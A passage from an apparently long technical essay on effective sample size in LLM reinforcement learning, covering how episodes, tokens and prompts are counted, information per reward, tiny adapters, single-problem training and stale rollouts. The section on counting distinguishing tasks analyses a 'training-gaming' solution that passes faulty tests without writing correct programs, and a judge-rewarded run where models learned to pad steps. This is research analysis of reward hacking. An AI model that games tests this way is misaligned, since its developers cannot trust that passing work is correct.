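| Prompt draws | 332,800 | 26,200 | 0.0038 | 0.00024 |
| Episodes | 5.3 million | 344,000 | 0.00029 | 0.00029 |
| Tokens | 21 billion | 896 million | 0.00000011 | 0.00045 |

n/log n is about 800,000 times larger for tokens than for steps, but the gap per episode differs by a factor of only 2.6, which comes from constants that the formula drops. Whatever the unit, B's total reward over the whole run must exceed A's by roughly 900 to 2,400 points, out of 5.3 million available for correct answers. Using 29 billion tokens instead of 21 billion changes the gap calculated from tokens by about 1%.

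Miscounting the episodes causes a much larger error. Epoch AI made its estimate before DeepSeek had published the batch size, so it assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. This gave 128 times the actual number of episodes. With that batch size, the smallest sufficient gap would have looked nearly a hundred times smaller than it was.

Setting n to 332,800 prompt draws while still averaging the gap per episode would raise the smallest sufficient gap from 0.00024 to 0.0038 per episode. This assumes that 16 answers to a question add no more to the effective sample size than one answer does, an assumption that needs evidence.

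These figures are calculated by treating one point of reward as one nat, and the gridworld agent needed over a thousand times as many trajectories as the same formula predicted, so the figures are not forecasts.

### Tokens or whole answers in the training objective

Developers also choose a unit when they write the training objective, and this choice can affect which solution the model learns. An objective that sums over an answer's tokens still treats the episode as the unit. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so multiplying each token's log probability by the answer's advantage and adding the results gives the same total as multiplying the whole answer's log probability by the advantage.

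The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers. A token in a 4,000-token answer therefore has a quarter of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that this bias can make wrong answers progressively longer. The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the bias and uses tokens more efficiently.

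Dividing by length can reverse a reward gap. Suppose half of the tasks take 1,000 tokens to answer and the other half take 9,000. Compared with solution A, solution B gets 0.01 more reward on the long tasks and 0.005 less on the short ones, so it gets 0.0025 more per episode on average. If training divides by length, the short tasks have nine times the weight of the long ones. The weighted gap is then 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.9 × 0.005, or −0.0035, so training pushes towards A.

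DAPO, a method from 2025, sums the terms for all tokens and divides once by the total number of tokens. If that total covers the whole batch, the division only rescales the update, and every episode keeps its proper weight. If it covers one prompt's group, prompts with long answers still count for less. So an objective that developers call "token-level" can still have the episode as its unit of reward.

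GSPO, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team, changes how training reweights answers written by a slightly older version of the model. Many methods calculate a ratio of new to old probability for each token and limit each token's influence separately. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer, because the reward also applies to the whole answer. The raw ratio would be unmanageable, since if each of 4,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 2 × 10^17 times more likely. GSPO therefore takes the 4,000th root, which gives 1.01.

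### At most one bit per episode

A separate argument counts the information in the rewards. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, John Schulman and the company's researchers point out that a simple policy-gradient update is the product of two things. One is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the answer more likely. The model determines this direction without any knowledge of the reward. The other is the advantage, which is a single number. Everything that the update G reveals about the unknown reward function R must therefore come through the advantage:

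information in G about R ≤ H(advantage)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. If an answer can only be right or wrong, its reward carries at most one bit, however long the answer or large the model. For R1-Zero the limit totals 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, with the same weight as accuracy. If both rewards are 0 or 1, their sum has three possible values and can carry up to 1.58 bits, but the format reward adds no information once the model always gets the format right.

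Most episodes carry less than one bit. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the entropy of the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The information per episode is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. It is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. If its pass rate on the training problems had risen the same way, the information per episode would have fallen from 0.99 bits to 0.47. An average pass rate can overstate the information. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest has an average of 50%, but its rewards carry no information once it has tried each problem.

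When the pass rate is low, the correct answer provides far more information than a grade. If a problem has a single correct answer and the model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, seeing the answer provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while a grade provides 0.011 bits on average. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The number of episodes needed grew with N when the model was trained on right-or-wrong rewards, but not when it was supervised (trained on the correct answer itself), as expected from the bits argument.

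Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per unit of computation. A pretraining token provides at most about 16 bits at first, and about 3 bits for most of pretraining, once the model can predict text fairly well. A reinforcement learning episode provides at most one bit after 10,000 tokens, or after a million on the longest tasks. The essay estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

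DeepSeek's runs fall within that range. According to Epoch AI, pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base used 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million GPU-hours. At 3 bits per token, that is roughly 17 million bits per GPU-hour. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 101,000 GPU-hours and provided at most 5.3 million bits, or 53 bits per GPU-hour, which is about 320,000 times less. These numbers are limits on what a model could learn, and it may have learned less.

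### How small an update is enough

If rewards carry so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes such a change by freezing the original weights and adding to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only the thin matrices, and their width is called the rank. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,192.

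Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The result also held for a different model on a larger and harder set of problems, where both kinds of training led to longer reasoning and more backtracking. But in supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as if they had run out of capacity. The company predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero.

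The match at rank 1 is a weak test of the bits argument. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold nearly 20 times as much information as the rewards could supply.

A much smaller adapter provides a stricter test. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, in which each trained number multiplies a fixed random matrix and many layers share the same numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

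| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy. The reinforcement learning run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, for a total of 90,000 episodes and at most 90,000 bits of information from the rewards. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, so the finished model can hold at most 0.23% of that maximum.

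Some of the 15-point gain in the first set-up may have come from adapting to the prompt format rather than from better reasoning. In a second set-up, with a different prompt format and harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. Across six benchmarks, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2.

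Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. All the tests were in mathematics.

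TinyLoRA also limits λ, which can't exceed 6.5 in a model with 13 trainable parameters. If the reward gap is 0.15 (the improvement from 76% to 91%), the ratio δλ/δ is at most 43 and the critical sample size is below 240 episodes. These bounds apply only within the 13-parameter family. In the full network, λ depends on all the weights around the solution, and nobody has measured it for these models.

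The limit also matters for unwanted behaviour. If training gaming were as close to the starting model as better arithmetic seems to be, complexity would do little to delay it. With δλ at 6.5, a run the size of R1-Zero's would favour the more complex solution even if its advantage were only 0.00002 per episode. Noise would be the larger obstacle, unless the advantage came from an all-or-nothing difference on rare tasks.

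### Whether denser rewards need larger adapters

If the number of bits determines how large an adapter has to be, rewards that carry more bits should require a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Gernitis, tested this in 54 small runs on mathematics problems. Some runs rewarded only the final answer. Others rewarded each reasoning step, using another model's judgement of whether the step looked sound. A third set rewarded each token according to how much more probability a larger teacher model assigned it than the model being trained did. Rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning with all three kinds of reward.

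Gernitis concludes that the information in the reward does not determine the LoRA rank needed. This makes the success of rank-1 LoRA weaker evidence that the rewards carried few bits. But the runs were short, with 100 steps and 1,600 episodes each, so even the denser rewards may not have supplied enough information to reach the capacity of the smallest adapter. Each test also used only 100 problems, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

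The same experiment shows that more information per episode does not always mean more learning. From a starting accuracy of 37.5%, the runs that rewarded only final answers reached about 52%, and those with a teacher reached 43%. The runs that rewarded each step peaked at 48% and then fell to zero. In those runs, the model that judged the steps never saw the correct answer, and extra steps earned extra reward, so the trained models learned to write more and more steps until they hit the length limit without giving an answer.

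Under other conditions, learning is much faster with dense rewards. Gernitis cites a Thinking Machines Lab report of a 50- to 100-fold speed-up from learning with a teacher. Partial credit could also raise the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though it doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. In the free energy formula, such rewards don't change the number of episodes, but they can increase the gap per episode if the extra detail distinguishes the solutions.

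### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has changed models far more than one might expect from these ratios. One reason is that the bits it provides all concern the task. Most of the information in pretraining text concerns other things, such as the exact wording of a comment, and is of little use to a model learning to solve equations.

Morris and colleagues explain in a similar way why supervised training needed larger updates. When a model answers the same problem several times, features that help it succeed appear more often in the rewarded answers. Irrelevant features, such as the choice of words, appear about equally often in rewarded and unrewarded answers, so their effects cancel. A worked solution has no reward labels to separate the two kinds of feature, so supervised training has to copy the incidental wording along with the useful steps.

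Another reason is that a pretrained model can already produce many behaviours, and selecting one takes few bits. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts can be specified with log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so 5.3 million bits would in principle be enough for over 260,000 such choices. Real training is much less efficient, because it can reward a behaviour only after the model produces it.

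A model that never succeeds gets no information from its grades, so it can't learn a language or a large body of facts through reinforcement learning alone. Developers often train a model on examples of a skill first, so that some of its attempts succeed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects the shortage of information in grades mainly to limit breadth, so that models improve greatly on the tasks they practise and little on others. R1-Zero's results offer some support. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it scored 77.9% on the AIME but only 46.6% on a benchmark of following instructions. DeepSeek-R1, whose training included general tasks, scored 83.3% on the instruction benchmark.

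### Does a cap on bits limit n?

R1-Zero's rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits, which equals its number of episodes only because each episode has one right-or-wrong reward. Bits and sample size measure different things, so the limit on bits does not show that n is at most 5.3 million. When the pass rate is not 50%, each reward carries less than one bit on average, and the number of bits falls below the number of episodes.

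If solution A passes 50% of the time and solution B passes 51% of the time, the reward gap is 0.01. Each reward carries almost a full bit, but nearly all of it is chance variation in whether an attempt succeeds. The rewards give only about 0.0002 nats per episode, on average, of information about which solution produced them. Training that adds up rewards still pushes towards B by 0.01 per episode.

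At a pass rate of 99%, each reward carries only 0.08 bits, about a twelfth as much as at 50%, but the same gap is easier to detect. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the noise threshold σ²/δ² falls from 2,500 episodes to 99. Replacing n with the number of bits would therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction.

The cap limits how many possibilities a learner can distinguish using the rewards. Thinking Machines Lab describes the bits as identifying one member of a set of possible reward functions. With k bits, a learner can distinguish at most 2^k of them. Specifying a complicated solution from scratch takes many more bits than choosing between two solutions that the model can already produce, which takes one.

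The complexity term gives an estimate of the number of bits needed. If B's λ is higher by 100, the term is 100 × log 5,324,800 after 5,324,800 episodes, which is about 1,550 nats, or 2,230 bits. The rewards in R1-Zero's run could carry up to 2,400 times as much. The cap would rule out B only if its λ were higher by about 240,000. The free energy formula already has a similar limit. A right-or-wrong reward can't produce a gap larger than 1, so over 5.3 million episodes a solution whose λ is higher by more than 344,000 can never have the lower free energy.

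## Training on one or two prompts: repetition and correlated rollouts

R1-Zero attempted each of its training prompts at least 25 times on average. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about two million attempts at a single maths problem. It improved on other problems about as much as it did when they trained it on 1,209 problems.

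### One problem, 1,024 attempts per step

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba pretrained for mathematics. The problem gives a rule for the pressure of wind on a sail and asks what wind speed would produce a certain pressure. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight rollouts per copy. The reward was 1 for answering 12.8, although 12.7 is more precise. Before this training, the model could already do almost everything except the final cube root. It answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%.

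The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Sail problem only | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

Training on a geometry problem worked slightly better for the smallest model, with an average score of 35.7. It raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy as training on all 1,209 problems. When Wang and colleagues gave 90% of the 1,209 problems random wrong answers, leaving about 120 correct, the average fell to 31.2, lower than from training on the sail problem alone.

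Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but scores on other problems kept rising. When the model trained on the geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million rollouts, the model's answers to it became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to other problems stayed readable and accurate.

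Training should have no further effect once every answer is right, because all the advantages are then zero. Wang and colleagues explain that they also rewarded varied output, with an entropy loss, and that this caused occasional mistakes. At 99.5% accuracy, for example, about 4% of groups of eight contain a mistake, so around five of the 128 groups in each step would still produce an update. Without the entropy loss, the model improved little after step 150.

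Much of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers. Before training, about 40% of the small model's answers on MATH500 ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving a final answer. Rewarding any answer in a readable format, right or wrong, raised the average from 17.6 to 29.2, a gain two-thirds as large as the one from rewarding the right answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, putting the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt raised the average to 37.4 without training.

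*Prompt replay* (2026) warns against using Qwen2.5-Math as the only test of a training method, because the model can improve even with spurious rewards. The Llama model gained far less, but it also gained little from the 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single synthetic problem combining several subjects improved reasoning beyond mathematics, in physics, chemistry and biology.

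### Two problems with rare successes and rare failures

In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two problems, with eight rollouts per problem at each step, for at most 500 steps. This comes to at most 8,000 rollouts, fewer than Wang and colleagues used in eight steps. The model initially solved one of the problems in about one of eight attempts and the other in about seven of eight.

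This choice uses the way GRPO scales advantages. If a share p of a group's answers is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). When one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets 2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. A single failure among eight gets −2.65 and each success gets 0.38, so the update mainly discourages that failure.

The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in the stated number of attempts.

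| Benchmark | Attempts | Untrained | Two problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1 | 45.8 | 65.6 | 76.2 |
| MATH500 | 64 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 93.1 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| AMC23 | 64 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 64 | 37.6 | 41.6 | 43.6 |

With a single attempt, the model trained on 1,209 problems was clearly better. Pang and colleagues say they used a batch of two prompts per update in all their runs. If that includes the run on the larger set, both models had the same number of rollouts and only the variety of problems differed.

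Small differences in score between ways of choosing the two problems are probably not meaningful. Pang and colleagues also changed the penalty for wrong answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that change almost exactly, yet their method scored 65.6% on MATH500, compared with 58.3% for ordinary GRPO on the same two problems. Chance variation between runs could explain much of that gap.

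### How often a prompt can repeat

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often each problem appeared. Repeating problems up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance on held-out problems, but at 100 repeats the models clearly overfitted. For example, with 50,000 problem draws, 2,000 distinct problems would work about as well as 50,000, but 500 would not.

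The single sail problem appeared about 179,000 times before the model's answers to it broke down, so 100 repeats is not a universal limit. The two studies used different models, and much of Wang and colleagues' gain came from learning the format, which a model can do with any problem.

Pretraining probably tolerates less repetition than reinforcement learning because it repeats the same text on every pass, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers each time. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites a widely used limit of about four passes, after which returns diminish, although one developer reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies an "effective reuse rate", which is how many times larger a fresh dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match several passes over the original. This rate is close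 to the number of passes at first but then grows more slowly, and the slowdown comes later for larger datasets. The paper's theory covers linear regression.

Most of the benefit still comes early. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) found that the first pass over a mathematics dataset accounted for about 80% of the total gain in two small models. In *EvoLM* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 examples for up to 32 passes, and its gains levelled off after four to eight. Beyond four passes, the share of correct attempts kept rising, but the number of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell. The extra passes made it more consistent on problems it could already solve but less likely to solve the others.

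New tasks can help after repetition has stopped working. *RLVE* (2025) started from a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score by 0.49 points. About 1,100 GPU-hours on new environments, which adjust their difficulty to the model, raised it by 3.37 points.

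### Variation between prompts and within them

Each rollout pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Pick one direction, such as the one that makes answers more readable, and measure how far each rollout pushes along it. These pushes vary for two reasons. Prompts differ in their average push, with variance V_b, and rollouts on the same prompt differ from that prompt's average, with variance V_w. If a batch has P prompts with m rollouts each, the variance of the batch's average push is

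V_b/P + V_w/(Pm)

More rollouts per prompt reduce only the second term. With a single prompt, the average converges to that prompt's mean as rollouts increase, but the full V_b remains.

The correlation between two rollouts on the same prompt is ρ = V_b/(V_b + V_w). Putting this into the formula gives the design effect for repeated measurements, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table shows how many independent rollouts a batch of 512 is equivalent to.

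| Batch | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 prompts, 2 rollouts each | 507 | 465 | 341 |
| 128 prompts, 4 rollouts each | 497 | 394 | 205 |
| 32 prompts, 16 rollouts each | 445 | 205 | 60 |
| 1 prompt, 512 rollouts | 84 | 10 | 2 |

If prompts cost nothing, more prompts always beat more rollouts per prompt. If a new prompt costs as much as c rollouts, because someone has to write it and check the answer, the best group size is

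m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, this is 3 when a prompt costs as much as one rollout and about 16 when it costs as much as 30 rollouts.

The group also provides the baseline, which the formula doesn't account for. A group of one has no baseline, and a very small group gives a noisy one. Tan and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on models with seven billion parameters. For a given number of problems, larger groups always did better. For a given amount of computation, small groups did better when that amount was low, and large groups did better when it was high.

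The correlation between rewards is easier to estimate than the correlation between pushes. If pass rates follow a symmetric beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions), Bay and Yearick's figure that 44% of groups of eight have no signal implies a reward correlation of about 0.54. But much of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between prompts, which GRPO removes by subtracting each group's average reward.

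How much a model can learn from one prompt depends on the lesson. If every prompt rewards readable answers about equally, the between-prompt variance V_b is small for that lesson, the correlation ρ between rollouts on the same prompt is near zero, and the model can learn it from one prompt nearly as well as from a thousand. This may be why one problem was enough to fix a model's format. If only one prompt in a hundred teaches a lesson, nearly all the variation is between prompts, and rollouts on the other 99 contribute nothing.

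### Groups that carry no signal

Many groups provide no signal because every answer in them gets the same reward. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* that usually fewer than half of the groups in ordinary GRPO training had mixed rewards. In the experiments in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the model failed all eight attempts on about 30% of prompts.

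DAPO generates extra groups and discards those without a signal, which improves results but requires many more rollouts. Three later methods reach similar scores with fewer rollouts. Mao and colleagues fill the gaps in each batch with mixed groups from recent steps. Zhang and colleagues stop sampling a prompt once the model gets it right, and if every attempt fails, they reuse a correct answer from earlier in training. *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) predicts which prompts will be useful before generating any answers.

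| Method | Task | Rollouts with DAPO's filter | Rollouts with the new method | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Number puzzles | 877,000 | 205,000 | 61.5 and 60.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, 7B model | 12,300 per step | 2,900 per step | 42.9 and 43.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics, 7B model | 13.1 million | 3.9 million | 57.8 and 59.7 |

On the number puzzles, ordinary GRPO used as many rollouts as Mao and colleagues' method (205,000) but scored only 51.6. A model can therefore learn very different amounts from two runs with the same nominal sample size.

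Within each step, Jiang and colleagues run a few rollouts on every prompt, then give the rest of a fixed total to the prompts whose rewards vary most. Their method reached the target accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts in mathematics, and matched GRPO's final result in coding with 1.49 times fewer. They prove that the spread of rewards in a group limits how large its gradient can be. But a large spread does not guarantee a useful gradient. Wu and colleagues found that, among prompts of similar difficulty, the model learned more from those where its answers were less predictable. The usefulness of many prompts also changed between steps 500 and 1,000, so a list of good prompts soon goes out of date.

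Leaving these groups out of n requires recomputing δ as the average reward gap over the remaining groups. If half of the groups have no signal and contributed nothing to the reward gap, leaving them out halves n but doubles δ, so nδ is unchanged. Halving n while keeping the old δ would count the missing signal twice.

### Counting the tasks on which two solutions differ

Repeating a prompt reinforces whatever earns reward on it, whether or not the developer wanted that behavior. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding the answer 4 on the sail problem, a wrong answer that the model sometimes guessed. The model learned to give that answer, and its accuracy on MATH500 reached only 57.0%, compared with 74.8% when the rewarded answer was 12.8. When they rewarded a number that the model never guessed, accuracy reached 64.4%.

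However, repetition can't separate two solutions that earn the same reward on the repeated prompt. A model that optimizes for solving the sail problem and one that optimizes for satisfying the grader would both answer 12.8. The reward gap δ on that prompt is zero, so nδ is still zero even after two million rollouts. Distinguishing an intended solution from a training-gaming one depends on the number of independent tasks on which their rewards differ.

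In the earlier programming example, 1% of the 10,000 tasks have a faulty test. The training-gaming solution, which aims to pass the tests rather than to write correct programs, would earn 1 more point per attempt on those 100 tasks and nothing extra on the other 9,900. With 16 attempts per task and ten passes through the set, the run has 1.6 million episodes, and this solution would earn 16,000 more points, all from the 100 faulty tasks.

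The same 1.6 million episodes could also be spread over fewer tasks, drawn at random from a large pool with the same 1% of faults:

| Different tasks | Attempts at each | Expected tasks that differ | Chance that none differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 16,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 160 | 100 | practically zero |

The average gap across all possible selections is 0.01 in every row. But in any single run with one task, the gap is almost certainly 0, and in rare cases it is 1. A developer who trained on 100 tasks and saw no gaming during training might have had no faulty tests among them.

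Whether 100 faulty tasks are enough to make a learner favor the training-gaming solution depends on whether it counts each task once or adds up rewards from every attempt. Suppose again that the training-gaming solution's λ is higher by 100. If the learner counts each task once, the linear term is 10,000 × 0.01, or 100, and the complexity term is 100 × log 10,000, or 921, so it favors the intended solution. It would need about 117,000 tasks, including about 1,170 faulty ones, to switch. If it adds up rewards from all 1.6 million episodes, the linear term is 16,000 and the complexity term is 1,429, so it favors the training-gaming solution. Gradient training probably adds up rewards too, so even a small number of faulty tasks may be harmful if the model sees them many times.

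A third solution is to write correct programs in general and memorise the 100 exceptions. It earns as much as the training-gaming solution on these tasks, so repetition cannot separate them by reward, and the simpler one is favoured. If each memorised exception added 2 to λ, memorising ten would add 20, much less than the 100 for training gaming, but memorising 100 would add 200. More faulty tasks would then make general training gaming more likely, while more attempts at the same few would only encourage the model to memorise them. The two solutions would behave differently only on new tasks with faulty tests.

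The 100 tasks also have to be independent. If one bug in a test generator caused all the faults, a model could learn a single exception for that bug, and the 100 tasks would be worth little more than one.

Repetition does help by giving a rare behaviour more chances to appear. Suppose the model writes a program to suit the test in one attempt in a thousand. On a faulty task, a group of 16 attempts would contain such a program only 1.6% of the time. In the other groups every attempt would fail, leaving no signal, even though the two solutions differ on this task. Over 160 attempts the chance rises to 15%, and over all 100 faulty tasks the run would produce about 16 such programs. Each would usually be the only success in its group, with an advantage of 3.9. Methods that bring back old successes would strengthen this effect, because the grader counts programs that exploit a faulty test as successes.

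A developer could estimate the number of distinguishing tasks before a run by instructing one copy of a model to solve each task as intended and another to pass the tests by any means, then counting the tasks on which their average rewards clearly differ. This count would be a lower bound because it would miss exploits that neither copy finds.

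## Stale rollouts in asynchronous training

DeepSeek made 16 updates to R1-Zero from each round of rollouts, so the last update used rollouts from a version of the model that was 15 updates old. Many newer systems train on even older rollouts to save time. Generating rollouts can take up to 70% of the running time, as Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *AIS*. A synchronous system also has to wait for the longest rollout in each batch. In an asynchronous system, some processors generate rollouts with a recent copy of the model while others keep updating the model.

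*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that a rollout becomes stale both while the system generates it and while it waits for the trainer. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, the number of updates since the rollout's copy of the model was made, from policy drift, how far the model's token probabilities have moved. The loss of effective sample size depends on the drift.

### Importance weights

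A learner can correct for drift by reweighting rollouts as Elliott and colleagues do in their posterior. A rollout's importance weight w is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy that generated it. The weights average 1 over the older copy's rollouts.

Weighted results are noisier than results from fresh rollouts, because a few rollouts can dominate the total. Suppose each rollout contributes a number g, such as its push on one parameter, and these numbers are independent with variance V. The weighted average Σwg/Σw has variance V × Σw²/(Σw)². An average of k fresh rollouts has variance V/k. The two are equally precise when

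k = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 15 rollouts have weight 1 and a sixteenth has weight 15, the effective sample size k is 30²/240, or 3.75. The derivation assumes that the weights are unrelated to the rollouts' contributions, so k is only a guide when the heavily weighted rollouts also have unusual rewards.

### How long episodes erode the sample

An episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens, so the log of the weight is a sum over tokens. If the log probabilities of T tokens shift independently, each with standard deviation s, the log-weight is roughly normal with variance σ² = Ts². The weights must average 1, which requires the log-weight to have a mean of −σ²/2. The average squared weight is then e^(σ²). In a large batch, the effective sample size as a share of the nominal one is 1 divided by the average squared weight:

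effective share = e^(−σ²)

| Tokens per episode | s = 0.005 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 37% | 2% |
| 65,536 | 19% | 0.1% | practically none |

Doubling the length of an episode squares the share, and doubling the drift per token raises it to the fourth power. Correlation between tokens lowers the share further. With 10,000 tokens and s = 0.01, a correlation of only 0.001 between every pair of tokens multiplies σ² by 11, which reduces the share from 37% to 0.002%.

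Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, show without a normal approximation that the share is at most e^(−KL), where KL is the KL divergence of the current model from the old copy. This bound can be loose. In the normal case KL is σ²/2, so at σ² = 1 the bound is 61% but the actual share is 37%.

Exact importance weights leave the expected pressure towards a better solution unchanged, so the linear term is still nδ on average. But the number of episodes needed for a gap to stand out from the noise rises in inverse proportion to the effective sample size as a share of the episodes collected. A gap of 0.01 that stands out after 2,500 fresh episodes would need about 6,800 stale ones at a share of 37%, and about 136,000 at 2%.

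The effective sample size, as a share of the batch, can look too high when it is measured on a small batch. In a batch of 512, the measured share is always at least 1/512, even if the true share is lower. If the batch happens to contain none of the rare answers with very large weights, the measured share will be much higher than the true share.

### Methods that measure the effective sample size

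In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rollouts up to ten updates old. The effective share collapsed first, then the model moved rapidly away from the copy that generated its data and its accuracy fell sharply. Their method, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective share relative to its on-policy value, so the learning rate halves if the share falls to a quarter of that value. VCPO also uses a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted update. Each component helped when tested separately.

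| Test | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Training remained stable even at a lag of 128 updates. The square-root rule comes from practice with Adam, where developers often scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The rule discounts stale data less than a statistician might. For example, Tanaka's treatment of clustered data reduces their weight in direct proportion to the effective sample size.

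Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, instead change the weights by raising each one to a power α between 0 and 1. They choose the largest α that keeps the effective share of each group above a target. If σ = 2, for example, α = 0.42 raises the share from 2% to 50%. The drawback is that the weighted sample then represents a policy partway between the old copy and the current model. At a lag of 32, this method averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative and 34.2% for GRPO.

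A third approach is to refresh the copy when the share falls too low. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on number puzzles while the copy kept its original weights. In the larger model, the effective share fell below one half at update 11, three updates earlier than the normal approximation predicted, because a few tokens had shifted far more than the rest. Importance-weighted training departed from on-policy training at the same point. Refreshing the copy whenever the share fell below one half prevented the collapses that occurred with other corrections.

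Li and colleagues computed this share from single tokens, which makes a threshold of one half much more lenient than it would be for whole episodes. If tokens are independent, a share of one half per token corresponds to about 0.1% for a ten-token answer.

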